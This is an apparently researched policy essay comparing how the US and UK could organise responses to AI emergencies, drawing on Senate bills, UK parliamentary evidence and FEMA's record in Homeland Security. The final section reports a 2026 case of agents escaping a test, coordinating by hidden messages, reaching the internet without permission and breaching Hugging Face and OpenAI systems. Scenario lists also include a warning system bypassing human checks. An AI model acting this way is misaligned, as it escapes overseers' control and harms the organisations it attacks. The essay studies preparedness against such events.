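Senators have concentrated on what happens before a model's release. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for the most powerful models, aimed at biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. Developers would have to notify the government of large training projects, protect their models from theft and get a licence before release. The senators left open who would run the system and gave four options:

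- *An interagency committee*, modelled on the one that reviews foreign investment in American companies.
- *The Commerce Department*, which has both the standards agency and the export-control office.
- *The Energy Department*, with its national laboratories, supercomputers and nuclear security staff.
- *A new agency*, on the grounds that the dangers don't fit neatly into any existing department's work.

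The four senators and Maggie Hassan chose the Commerce Department in their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, introduced on 19 December 2024. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office there, led by a new under secretary, with the power to block the release of a model that lacked adequate safeguards. It expired two weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired from the Senate at the same time. The framework was never a bill, so neither proposal has legal force.

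The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced models. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as model weights on request. Any developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

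A seldom-mentioned advantage of the Energy Department is that its nuclear weapons agency already runs the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose scientists help the FBI find and disable nuclear devices and advise relief workers on radiation. They provide technical knowledge without taking command. An AI team could work the same way, although copies of a model, unlike a nuclear device, may not stay in one place.

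Both bills would give an official the legal power to keep a dangerous model off the market, which no federal body has now. They would help much less after a model escapes. A review office could refuse to approve an agent, but it wouldn't find the copies of one that had escaped during testing, as an OpenAI agent did in July. Both bills also use a fixed threshold for training computation, which would become less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less.

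### Coordination from the centre

Britain already has a general rule for dividing emergencies among departments. According to the UK Government, each risk in the national assessment has a lead department that plans for it. The health department leads on pandemics, for example, and the Cabinet Office supports departments and coordinates them when a crisis involves more than one. Supporters of this design would not need to create a new body for AI, but would still have to decide which department leads and whether it has the powers it needs.

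The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted by Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). It made 34 proposals, which it hoped ministers would include in a long-delayed AI bill. Under these proposals, companies would have to report serious AI security incidents, officials would hold regular exercises, and the government could force companies to share information and cut off access to a model.

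The centre's claim needs some qualification, because ministers could still use their general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. But a specific power to cut off a model would be far more useful, especially if officials and companies had practised using it. Britain still has no such law. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on its coming review of the 2004 Act, and the review is another chance to add one.

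In February 2026 the centre published a report on how Britain should govern the risk of losing control of AI. The centre is also developing a method for detecting and analysing worrying behaviour by autonomous systems, according to Longterm Wiki. A lead department would need a similar method to learn of AI accidents outside cybersecurity.

Three former insiders discussed the lead-department model with the House of Lords National Resilience Committee on 9 July 2026, and the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records many complaints about it. Pauline Neville-Jones, a former security minister, recalled departments reaching agreement in the Cabinet Office and the lead department's minister then doing something quite different. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, said that departments should not "mark their own homework" and that once a risk has a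 lead department, others sometimes assume it is no longer their concern.

All three would keep the model anyway. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, pointed out that departments hold the legal powers, so a central body would have to work through them or take those powers away. He also thought a country that concentrated its response in one place might only be "able to do one thing at once". Neville-Jones added that money goes to the minister who answers for a department, which makes the responsibility hard to move. De Minckwitz doubted Britain could afford its own version of FEMA.

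They disagreed more about how much the centre of government should do. De Minckwitz wanted the Cabinet Office to test departments' plans regularly and to lead the response to a catastrophe such as a pandemic. He and Neville-Jones favoured a minister for resilience and more regular meetings of ministers. McGuinness replied that Britain already had such a minister, and that extra committees soon become redundant. In his own job, his only real powers were to call a meeting, ask the Treasury to squeeze a department's budget, or get the prime minister to reprimand a minister.

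When a member suggested a structure with the intelligence services at the top, McGuinness said the idea unnerved him. The services supply only a tiny part of the information a government needs in a crisis, he said, and many emergencies have natural causes. His objection would apply equally to the intelligence-led Super Intelligence Force in the United States.

Britain has strengthened central oversight of emergency planning since the pandemic. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government reported that a single committee of ministers, the National Security Council (Resilience), has overseen long-term preparation since July 2024, and that the Cabinet Office and lead departments have revised the arrangements for each catastrophic risk. The AI Security Institute's move to the Cabinet Office makes that department the obvious lead for AI emergencies, but it would then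 have to check its own plans as well as those of other departments.

Some researchers would guard against this by separating the people who own a risk from those who check their work. The Future of Humanity Institute (2021) at Oxford proposed eight government units, each responsible day to day for one group of extreme risks, as the first of three lines of defence. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord proposed putting a biological unit in the health department and a defence and cyber unit in the Ministry of Defence, which would also keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. James Ginns likewise told a UK Parliament committee that someone outside the group that owns a risk, such as a new pathogen, should oversee that group's work. On that principle, the Cabinet Office could lead on AI if somebody else audited its plans.

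### Borrowing the experts

Whichever body leads will need people who understand AI, and most of them work elsewhere. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law & AI and partners, examines how the US government could bring in outside specialists within days. Keeping hundreds of them on staff at competitive salaries would cost too much, and their knowledge of the newest models would soon be out of date.

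The report describes seven emergencies that could happen within two to five years. In three of them, someone attacks: a foreign state hides a trigger in an AI system that protects the power grid, hackers steal and publish a model with strong biological skills, and a criminal gets round a model's safeguards to design a pathogen. The other four start with a system doing something that its makers didn't intend:

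- A commercial model works out secret details of American spy satellites from public sources.
- A military warning system invents evidence of an imminent attack and skips the human check on its alerts.
- A drug company's agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to recruit people online to put it in a reservoir.
- An espionage agent built by American intelligence escapes during a test and spreads to computers in Europe, Russia and China.

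The case for putting a security agency in charge is harder to make if the agency has lost control of an AI agent it built as a secret weapon. The people who built the agent would know most about how to find it, but they would also have reason to play down what had happened. They might need to share details of the weapon with foreign cloud companies, which would be difficult for any intelligence service. An outside team with security clearances could help, provided it didn't report to that agency.

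At present the government couldn't assemble such a team in time. Even its faster hiring methods usually take three to six months. One allows agencies to borrow staff from universities and non-profits but not from AI companies. Another allows them to hire consultants, but not for work that regular employees already do. The third has fewer limits on the work, but agencies can't share the cost with an employer. A clearance for the most sensitive secrets takes at least six months and often a year or more. Non-citizens can't get one, and most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad.

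There are also more ordinary obstacles to hiring AI experts. Staff at AI companies often own shares or options that create a conflict of interest, and few would sell them to do a few weeks of public service. Past drug use can delay or prevent a clearance. Hiring managers may not know enough about AI to tell a good candidate from a bad one, and agencies could end up competing for the same person during a crisis. Homeland Security hired about 50 AI staff in a rush in 2024, but a number have since left.

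The Institute for Law & AI and its partners therefore propose a National AI Reserve Corps. It would recruit and clear specialists in advance, train them with the agencies they might join, and call them up when needed, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The report compares four possible homes for the corps. The White House has prestige but little capacity to run operations, and a new president might abolish the corps. The Energy Department has scientists, but responding to emergencies is not its main job. Homeland Security has the right legal powers and experience of adding staff quickly in emergencies, but its reputation might put off recruits. NIST, the standards agency, has the testing centre but few resources and little experience of crises.

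The reserve corps is the most useful of the add-on proposals because it would help under any lead agency. It would be hard to staff fully, though, since an AI company whose model had caused the emergency would want to keep its best engineers. The corps also wouldn't settle who is in charge. Reservists could trace a fault and recommend shutting down the grid's AI system, but someone with legal authority would have to accept the advice. A report from Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, has proposed a broader civil resilience reserve of engineers and other experts, which could include AI specialists.

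### The problem of the handover

The main objection to dividing the work is that the response can go wrong when one body has to hand an emergency to another. In the surge-capacity report's grid scenario, government experts expected a task force to include the FBI, the intelligence director's office, the Energy Department, CISA, CAISI, FEMA and the electricity regulators. The grid operators suspect that their defensive AI is ignoring an attacker, but switching it off would leave them with older, fragmented systems during a foreign crisis. Intelligence officers might want to leave it running so they could watch the attacker, while emergency managers might want it off before hospitals lost power. Unless one official could decide, the operators would have to choose on their own.

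In a mild real example, the American outages of November 2026, the Secretary of Homeland Security and transport officials gave the public different explanations, and nobody was clearly responsible for stating the government's view of the cause.

Supporters of a division reply that governments can prevent this by naming the leads in advance and practising. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and infrastructure protection all assign these responsibilities before a crisis. AI companies' safety policies specify what will make each company act, but mostly concern its own decisions. The companies, utilities and agencies might first learn one another's plans during a crisis.

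Mengesha proposes a public registry to fix that. An authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, when and with what resources. The authority would then compare the plans and might find, for example, that a utility expected its cloud provider to disconnect a rogue AI agent at once, while the provider planned to wait for a court order. Companies that filed good plans could get easier access to public contracts, and those that failed to follow their plans could forfeit a bond. No government has tried this for AI, and companies may resist committing to a response in advance.

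Exercises expose weak points. De Minckwitz told the National Resilience Committee that Mighty Oak, a British exercise on a national power cut, had been extremely useful in showing where the system would fail first. He wanted the government to publish the results of its exercises along with a plan to fix the problems. Britain has good reason to follow that advice. Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic exercise, exposed serious weaknesses, many of which the government still hadn't dealt with when Covid-19 arrived.

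Putting everything in one body doesn't remove handoffs either. CISA and FEMA both belong to Homeland Security, but an AI incident would still have to pass from the people who understand networks to the people who run relief. A single secretary can settle a dispute between the two agencies faster than two departments could, but can't settle disputes involving the FBI, the NSA or the companies, which would remain outside under almost any reorganisation.

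The reply therefore works well for handovers between bodies that already have the powers they need. The FBI and FEMA, for example, can agree in advance who commands a scene and test the agreement in an exercise. The reply works badly for stopping a runaway AI system, because American officials have no quick, lawful way to stop one. Naming a lead for that task would give the public someone to blame, but it wouldn't give the lead the power to act. Congress or Parliament would have to create that power first, and of the designs discussed here, only the British proposals clearly include one for use during an emergency.

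| Design | Who leads | Main powers | Who acts in the first hours | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by phase (1995) | FBI, then FEMA | Each agency's existing powers | FBI commander, with FEMA alongside | Replaced in 2003 |
| Merged incident management (2003) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Coordination only | The Secretary, once one of four conditions applies | Basis of later federal planning |
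| Early-warning system | Export-control office, with a lead agency for each danger | Compulsory reports from developers | Lead agency; the president for the gravest threats | Proposal; parts exist on a voluntary basis |
| Homeland Security with a civil reporting office | Homeland Security | Few new powers | Homeland Security and infrastructure agencies | Proposal |
| Testing centre as lead agency | CAISI, with a White House working group | Voluntary at first, compulsory if that fails | Not settled | Proposal; the White House went another way |
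| Incident regime | A government agency | Power to demand information and model access | The agency coordinates containment | Proposal |
| AI Safety Review Office | Commerce Department | Can block a release | Not settled | Bill expired in January 2025 |
| Energy Department testing programme | Energy Department | Compulsory testing and large fines | Not settled | Bill introduced in 2025, not law |
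| British lead department with new AI powers | A lead department, with the Cabinet Office coordinating | Could force companies to share information and cut off a model | Lead department; Cabinet Office in a catastrophe | Lead-department model in use; AI powers only proposed |
| National AI Reserve Corps | An office in one of four existing bodies | None of its own | Reservists advise the lead agency | Proposal |

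## Does a security home crowd out other dangers? The US homeland security record

The United States moved its emergency agency into a security department, which is the closest thing to a real test of whether security crowds out other dangers. FEMA was independent from 1979 until 2003, when it joined the new Department of Homeland Security. Its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was a notorious failure, and many critics blamed the department's preoccupation with terrorism. Terrorism did take most federal preparedness money. But FEMA had also failed when it was independent, and it did better just weeks after Katrina while still in the department.

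### From civil defence to all hazards

FEMA grew out of civil defence, the effort to protect civilians from enemy attack. In 1950 Congress passed one law on civil defence and another on disaster relief, and expected a single agency to handle both. According to Finn's *Catastrophe Is Not the End but the Beginning*, President Truman instead split the work between two agencies, then moved disaster relief into the civil defence agency two years later. President Eisenhower consolidated the two further in 1958, and President Kennedy separated them again.

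President Carter reunited civil defence and disaster relief in FEMA, which absorbed the Pentagon's civil defence agency and offices for disaster relief, flood insurance and fire prevention. The Reagan administration then tried to revive civil defence, but Congress blocked its budget request. *Back to the Future* (Lawhon, 2024) recounts how FEMA gradually turned to all-hazards planning instead. Lawhon is an Army officer who spent a year at FEMA as a planner.

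FEMA had a poor reputation in its early years. Finn, drawing on the political scientist Patrick Roberts, describes political appointments that led to scandals and allegations of mismanagement. When Hurricane Andrew devastated much of South Florida in August 1992, the agency was slow to help.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the response. According to *Federal Emergency Management Agency*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Jenkins, 2006), the auditors recommended that FEMA assess the damage itself after a catastrophe and tell state and local officials what help was available. They also recommended that one person, answerable to the president, lead the federal response.

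FEMA already had many of the people and much of the equipment it needed for Hurricane Andrew. They belonged to its National Preparedness Directorate, which worked mainly on national security emergencies such as nuclear war. Constant planning and exercises had made the directorate good at logistics and communications, and it could send teams quickly to any part of the country. These skills could have helped the hurricane's victims, but FEMA as a whole was not ready to use them well.

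In 1993 President Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, who had run the Arkansas emergency office, to lead FEMA. The all-hazards approach became firmly established under Witt. Congress repealed the old civil defence law in 1994 and moved the remaining programmes to FEMA, and in 1996 Clinton gave Witt a seat in the cabinet. FEMA's reputation improved greatly in these years.

### Homeland Security and Katrina

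After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put FEMA and 21 other agencies into the new Department of Homeland Security. FEMA's director lost the cabinet seat and direct access to the president, both of which went to the department's secretary. Congress also split preparedness between two directorates, one for terrorism and another, which included most of FEMA, for other disasters. Over the next two years, the department moved more of FEMA's preparedness work elsewhere.

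This separated many of the people who trained and funded local responders from the people who would work with them in a disaster. GAO quoted one participant in the Katrina response as saying that the aftermath of a disaster was "no time to be exchanging business cards".

Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. It killed 1,833 people and did $108 billion of damage, by Finn's figures. The storm destroyed communications that local responders relied on, and FEMA struggled to find enough trained staff and to deliver and track supplies.

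The new arrangements also left officials unsure who was in charge. Under disaster law, a Federal Coordinating Officer appointed by FEMA directed federal aid. Under the department's new response plan, the secretary also sent a Principal Federal Official to oversee the response. A state official who needed buses might not have known which of them to ask. The White House later proposed giving the Principal Federal Official more authority, while the Senate inquiry recommended abolishing the post in declared disasters.

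Jenkins summarises the main findings of the House and Senate inquiries. The House committee found that senior officials did not know their roles under the new plan, and that FEMA had lost many of its top disaster specialists since 2002. The Senate committee concluded that FEMA lacked the resources for a catastrophe. It proposed a new emergency organisation to reunite preparedness and response, but wanted to keep it inside Homeland Security.

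A year before Katrina, an exercise called Hurricane Pam had simulated a severe storm hitting New Orleans. The House committee found that governments at every level had recognised the danger but had not finished acting on the exercise's lessons.

Congress decided not to make FEMA independent and tried to protect it inside the Department of Homeland Security. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2007) reports that the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 gave FEMA a new mission and new leadership posts, and returned many of its preparedness duties. The act also required the administrator to have emergency management experience, and barred the secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions or permanently diverting its assets to another part of the department. The department could still assign FEMA's staff elsewhere if this didn't reduce the agency's ability to do its work.

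### Twelve attacks and three natural disasters

The best evidence for crowding-out comes from the department's planning and spending before Katrina. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, which the department used to decide what police, fire crews, medical teams and other responders needed to be able to do. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear explosion, an anthrax release and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. None covered a flood, the country's most frequent natural disaster, or an industrial accident.

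GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), released 18 days before Katrina reached Louisiana, includes Homeland Security officials' explanation of the choice. They said the council had left out events that it thought responders could already handle, or that needed only some of the capabilities required by the other scenarios. Officials were also less worried about planning for natural disasters, because they had plenty of experience with them and good data on where and when they happen.

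The department built its preparedness system on the scenarios. It listed more than 1,600 tasks that the 15 scenarios would require and grouped about 300 critical ones into 36 capabilities that responders across the country should have or be able to call on. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System* explains that these documents were meant to guide federal funding, so a bias in the scenarios could eventually affect what a county fire department was able to buy.

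Mengesha, Collins and colleagues write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that the twelve terrorism scenarios skewed the list of capabilities at the expense of other threats. The list only partly supports this. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue, applied to all kinds of disaster. Department officials estimated that responders would have to perform about 80% of the tasks whichever scenario occurred.

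The bias was stronger in work done before a disaster. All five prevention capabilities were about terrorism, as was critical infrastructure protection. GAO pointed out that many infrastructure protection tasks, such as changing building codes, had traditionally reduced damage from floods and earthquakes too. A local official who read the list literally might have planned to protect a bridge from bombers but overlooked the risk of flooding.

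### Where the grants went

The grants show a much clearer tilt. GAO's figures for 2005 cover the money that Congress gave the department to help local responders prepare.

| Grant programme | Main purpose | Amount in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Grant | Terrorism | About $1.1 billion |
| Urban Area Security Initiative | Terrorism | $885 million |
| Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention | Terrorism | $400 million |
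| Assistance to Firefighters | All hazards | $715 million |
| Emergency Management Performance Grant | All hazards | $180 million |
| Smaller programmes | All hazards | $65 million |

Almost three-quarters of the money went to the terrorism programmes. Programmes related to the two largest had received a combined $130 million or so in 2001, so their funding had grown roughly fifteenfold in four years.

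Other dangers mostly received a smaller share of a growing budget rather than less money. Funding for all-hazards grants rose between 2001 and 2005, but more slowly than the budget as a whole. By the end of this period, some of it was falling. Grants to fire departments fell from $750 million in 2004 to $715 million in 2005, and the administration asked for only $500 million for 2006.

Many of the responders GAO interviewed disliked these priorities. Of the 39 departments that answered a question about federal training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. One official preferred equipment that crews could use every day to equipment "rotting on the shelf". GAO did not choose the departments at random, so these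 results can't be generalized to the whole country.

Terrorism grants could still help with ordinary disasters. The department said it allowed dual-use purchases, and a radio bought for a terrorist attack works equally well in a flood. State and local officials told GAO they had found most of their training and equipment useful in both kinds of emergency. The grant shares therefore overestimate the loss to preparedness for other dangers.

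After Katrina, Comptroller General David Walker, the head of GAO, criticised the response plan. He said the guidelines used for Katrina were geared more towards a terrorist attack than a natural disaster and had left states and localities ill-prepared, according to Government Executive's *Reports call for improvements to DHS response plans* (2006). GAO had judged the same plan to be genuinely all-hazards in a report the previous year. A plan can cover every hazard on paper and still suit a sudden attack better than a storm that officials can see coming for days. People have argued for years over whether the department's policies helped or hindered responders in Katrina, as Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted.

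### What happened inside FEMA

FEMA's budget was just as unsettled. GAO's *Budget Issues* (2007) found that over $1.3 billion in new or expanded programmes moved into FEMA between the start of the 2003 fiscal year and the end of 2005, while nearly $1.5 billion moved out. FEMA had to manage these changes with about the same number of staff. It also helped pay the new department's costs and, judging by its bills, may have paid more than its share compared with several larger agencies.

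FEMA's regular funding outside the disaster relief fund rose from about $840 million in 2001 to $1.05 billion in 2005, not adjusted for inflation, so the budget as a whole doesn't show a simple cut, though. It exceeded $2.5 billion in 2003 because of programmes that FEMA held only temporarily. GAO couldn't determine how much money FEMA's day-to-day work had gained or lost, because FEMA's records weren't good enough.

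That was partly FEMA's fault. It had no strategic plan for its workforce and no plan to keep its ordinary programmes running when staff were sent to a disaster. A year after Katrina, Walker was still complaining about hundreds of vacant posts. Joining the department made these weaknesses harder to manage, but a better-run agency would have handled the move better.

### Failure and success on both sides of the move

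FEMA's record is more mixed than success while it was independent and failure after it joined a security department, which suggests that the move was not the main cause of its problems.

| Test | FEMA's position | Performance | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | Independent | Slow to act | Weak leadership; national security staff and equipment poorly used |
| Disasters of the later 1990s | Independent, in the cabinet from 1996 | Much better regarded | An experienced director with the president's support |
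| Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | In Homeland Security | Failed | Lost specialists, unclear roles and a huge storm |
| Hurricane Rita, September 2005 | In Homeland Security | Much better | Fresh lessons from Katrina |
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | In Homeland Security | Fairly well regarded | The 2006 reforms and an experienced administrator |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | In Homeland Security | Struggled to supply Puerto Rico | A remote island, and two other major hurricanes shortly before |

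Rita is the most striking case because it came less than a month after Katrina, too soon for a reorganisation to make a difference. Jenkins used it to argue that a clear mission, experienced leaders, enough resources and realistic exercises mattered more to success than organisational change. The comparison is imperfect, however, because officials who had just lived through Katrina were unusually alert.

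Hurricane Andrew is also evidence against the simple version of crowding-out, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because FEMA still had a large national security mission in 1992 even though it was independent. Sociologist Charles Perrow argued that presidents had used FEMA for their own purposes, giving priority to nuclear war planning under Reagan and to terrorism under George W. Bush. On his account, both failures followed periods in which a security mission had distorted the agency, and independence alone had not protected it.

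Leadership probably explains a good deal. Witt had managed emergencies before coming to Washington, while Michael Brown, who led FEMA during Katrina, had worked for an Arabian horse association. But an agency's place in government can affect who wants to lead it and who stays. The specialists who left after 2002 did so around the time of the move, although the House committee's figures don't show how many left because of it.

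Roberts argued that FEMA won its autonomy in the 1990s through its reputation, because politicians and state officials had come to trust the agency with natural disasters under Witt's leadership. That reputation gave FEMA little protection once Witt had left and terrorism became the national priority. With the 2006 act, Congress tried to put some of that autonomy into law so that it would depend less on one director.

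The effect of money can't be separated neatly from the effects of these other causes. Congress required the largest grant programmes to focus on terrorism after the 11 September attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and it might well have done the same if FEMA had stayed independent. The department's structure made the shift easier and probably larger, but nobody can know what the budget would have been without that structure.

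Other scholars thought the damage went beyond budgets. Kathleen Tierney, a sociologist who studies disasters, argued that policy after the September 11 attacks gave police and military thinking too much influence and neglected research on how people behave in disasters. William Waugh, a scholar of public administration, saw a clash between homeland security's preference for command and emergency management's reliance on cooperation with local governments and volunteers. These arguments help explain the confusion during Hurricane Katrina, when federal officials needed the trust and knowledge of people they could not command. They are harder to test than claims about grant spending, and FEMA's better response to Hurricane Rita shows that the clash did not make success impossible.

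### The diversion to immigration enforcement

In 2025 immigration enforcement competed for FEMA's resources. Campbell and Louis-Charles, two disaster researchers, write that the government rerouted vital resources meant for hurricane preparation to immigration enforcement and border security. That August, Homeland Security assigned some FEMA employees to help its immigration agency hire and vet new officers. The department said FEMA remained ready for hurricane season.

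This is the most direct example of crowding-out in FEMA's history, because one part of the department took people from another for a different mission. It is hard to say how much damage this did, because Campbell and Louis-Charles give no figures and a temporary loss of office staff need not slow the response to a particular storm. The episode does show the limits of the 2006 act, which permits such assignments as long as FEMA can still do its work. The department that wants the staff makes the initial judgement about whether FEMA can.

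Campbell and Louis-Charles are equally worried about trust. Immigrants may avoid a public shelter if they think the people running it work with immigration officers, and an emergency manager can't easily warn people who avoid the government. They would make FEMA independent again, as the bill before the House would, and have it adopt humanitarian principles such as neutrality. Independence would remove the secretary's power to reassign staff, but it wouldn't stop a president from doing something similar or protect the agency from budget cuts like those in 2025.

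A security mission can also lose priority inside a security department. Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, created in 2018, worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In 2024 it reported on how AI could make such weapons easier to develop. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the office and dividing its work among other parts of the department.

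Closing an office doesn't necessarily end its work, so this is weaker evidence of crowding-out than the transfer of FEMA's staff. But it suggests that a security department may not be a safe home for AI risk, because even an office that dealt with some of the deadliest attacks imaginable had no secure place in a department with other priorities.

### What carries over to AI

FEMA's history is a poor guide to some of the proposals for AI. In 2003 Congress moved an existing disaster agency into a security department. Giving the NSA a new job testing AI models would leave FEMA's staff and place in the hierarchy unchanged, and would not automatically shift resources from natural disasters to cyberattacks. The risk of crowding out other dangers would be greater if Homeland Security led on AI, as CSET proposes, because the same secretary would divide money and attention among AI, immigration, cyberattacks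 and floods.

The danger of biased scenarios applies more directly to AI. A planner who thinks mainly about terrorists with AI-designed diseases will probably ask for intelligence and police work, and may overlook a hospital whose AI scheduling agent fails. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing in advance the main ways scenarios can differ, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and then covering every combination. They say this makes bias visible but don't claim that it removes bias altogether.

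This kind of bias could do more harm with AI than it did with natural disasters. The department was able to treat prevention as counter-terrorism partly because nobody knows how to prevent a hurricane. But people can prevent many AI accidents, for instance by testing a grid agent before it controls real power lines. If planners copied the 2005 list for AI and put only counter-terrorism under prevention, they would leave out accident prevention.

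The American record can't show how likely any of this is, because it covers one agency in one country, and the move came right after the deadliest terrorist attack in American history. An AI accident could instead draw public attention towards engineering failures and away from attackers. A stronger test would compare how budgets, exercises and responses changed in several countries that placed similar risks in different institutions.

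### When general planners neglect attacks

A general emergency agency might make the opposite mistake, spending its time on yearly floods and fires and neglecting the rare attack. Those who favor security agencies often assume this would happen, but they need evidence for it, just as their opponents need evidence that a security agency would crowd out other dangers.

Lawhon reports that when FEMA's planners returned to the threat of attack by a foreign state, they had lost much of the agency's earlier knowledge. They and their military colleagues recovered many Cold War documents from former employees and the Library of Congress, which suggests that FEMA had not kept its plans for attacks up to date. They used the documents to help plan for missile strikes and the effects of cyberattacks. The old guides set out the decisions leaders would face in a catastrophe and how quickly they would have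 to make them.

Lawhon also points out that general planning can hide how heavily FEMA depends on the armed forces, which received 72% of the disaster relief money that FEMA spent on tasks it assigned to other agencies between 2005 and 2014. In a war, the same units might be needed abroad just as an enemy attacked at home. A plan that works well for hurricanes could therefore fail in a war, even if the damage to homes looked the same. Lawhon quotes the scholar David McIntyre, who called the all-hazards approach "a great way to build firemen" but doubted its value for strategy.

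Lawhon's account comes from one officer's year at the agency, and it shows neglected plans rather than a failed response. Other evidence suggests that emergency managers didn't ignore terrorism when they were independent. According to a statement at a U.S. House hearing after the 11 September attacks, FEMA had already been teaching courses on weapons of mass destruction, and the federal response plan had a terrorism annex. By that account, many agencies were already interested in the threat before the attacks, and what they mainly lacked was coordination.

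The response to the attack on the Pentagon also showed that general emergency skills can work in an attack. One expert told GAO that responders there had combined familiar routines for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. But none of those routines would have stopped the hijackers, and less familiar attacks could be harder to manage. Twelve of the departments that GAO interviewed in 2004 and 2005 named radiological and biological attacks among the events they were least prepared for, after almost four years in which most of the new money had gone to preparing for terrorism.

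## Can one organisation handle both attacks and accidents?

Governments often use the cause of an emergency to decide which agency leads the response. In the United States, the FBI takes the lead on a terrorist bombing because it is a crime. An AI incident is harder to assign, because in the first hours nobody may know whether a thief, a foreign state or the AI system itself is responsible. All three can leave the same traces in a computer log. Officials can't choose the right lead agency until someone has found the cause, which is one of the lead agency's main jobs.

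The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long the doubt can last. None came close to a catastrophe, and the AI companies had an advantage a government wouldn't have, because the systems responsible were their own.

### Nine days at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through monitoring that uses AI to separate real alarms from false ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system. The company didn't know which model powered the system, or whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or was running an open model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as most victims would.

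The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity in its research systems that seemed unrelated to Hugging Face at the time. A day later, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

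Each company could act only on its own systems. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt its machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and not knowing who was responsible did little to delay this work. But only OpenAI could stop the agents, and they kept running for most of another week because the cause was still unknown. Between 13 and 19 July, they attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

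No government agency visibly led the response. Hugging Face had complained to law enforcement. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*), and the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). By early August, Democrats and some of Trump's supporters were blaming his ties to the technology industry for the limited federal response (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue*).

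OpenAI's announcement made an apparent crime look like an accident. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. If the cause had decided which agency led, the police would have had to hand the case to an accident investigator, and the United States doesn't have one for AI. In October, lawmakers and legal experts were still debating whether to hold AI companies liable under the main federal hacking statute, consumer-protection rules or a new law, as Johnson (2026) explained in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

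### What went wrong inside OpenAI

OpenAI employs both security staff and AI researchers, but its earlier mistakes are a small piece of evidence that putting both kinds of expert in one organisation isn't always enough. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

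On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, responders opened a security incident. They fixed the weakness they had found, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not see how significant the agents' messages were. By 8 July the agents were on the internet again.

The repair was reasonable as security work, but nobody in charge seems to have asked why agents that should have been working alone were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

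OpenAI has concluded that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is now specifying which teams must join a response and who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify victims or approve a restart. Under another new rule, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an urgent alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity, even if they don't know the cause. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this is the company's own judgement in hindsight.

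Security monitoring raised the alarm at both companies, so security staff deserve some credit for detection. A security agency could probably notice many AI accidents if they looked like hacking.

Explaining an accident takes other skills. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved, and three investigators spent a total of six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review did not cover the missed warnings of May and June.

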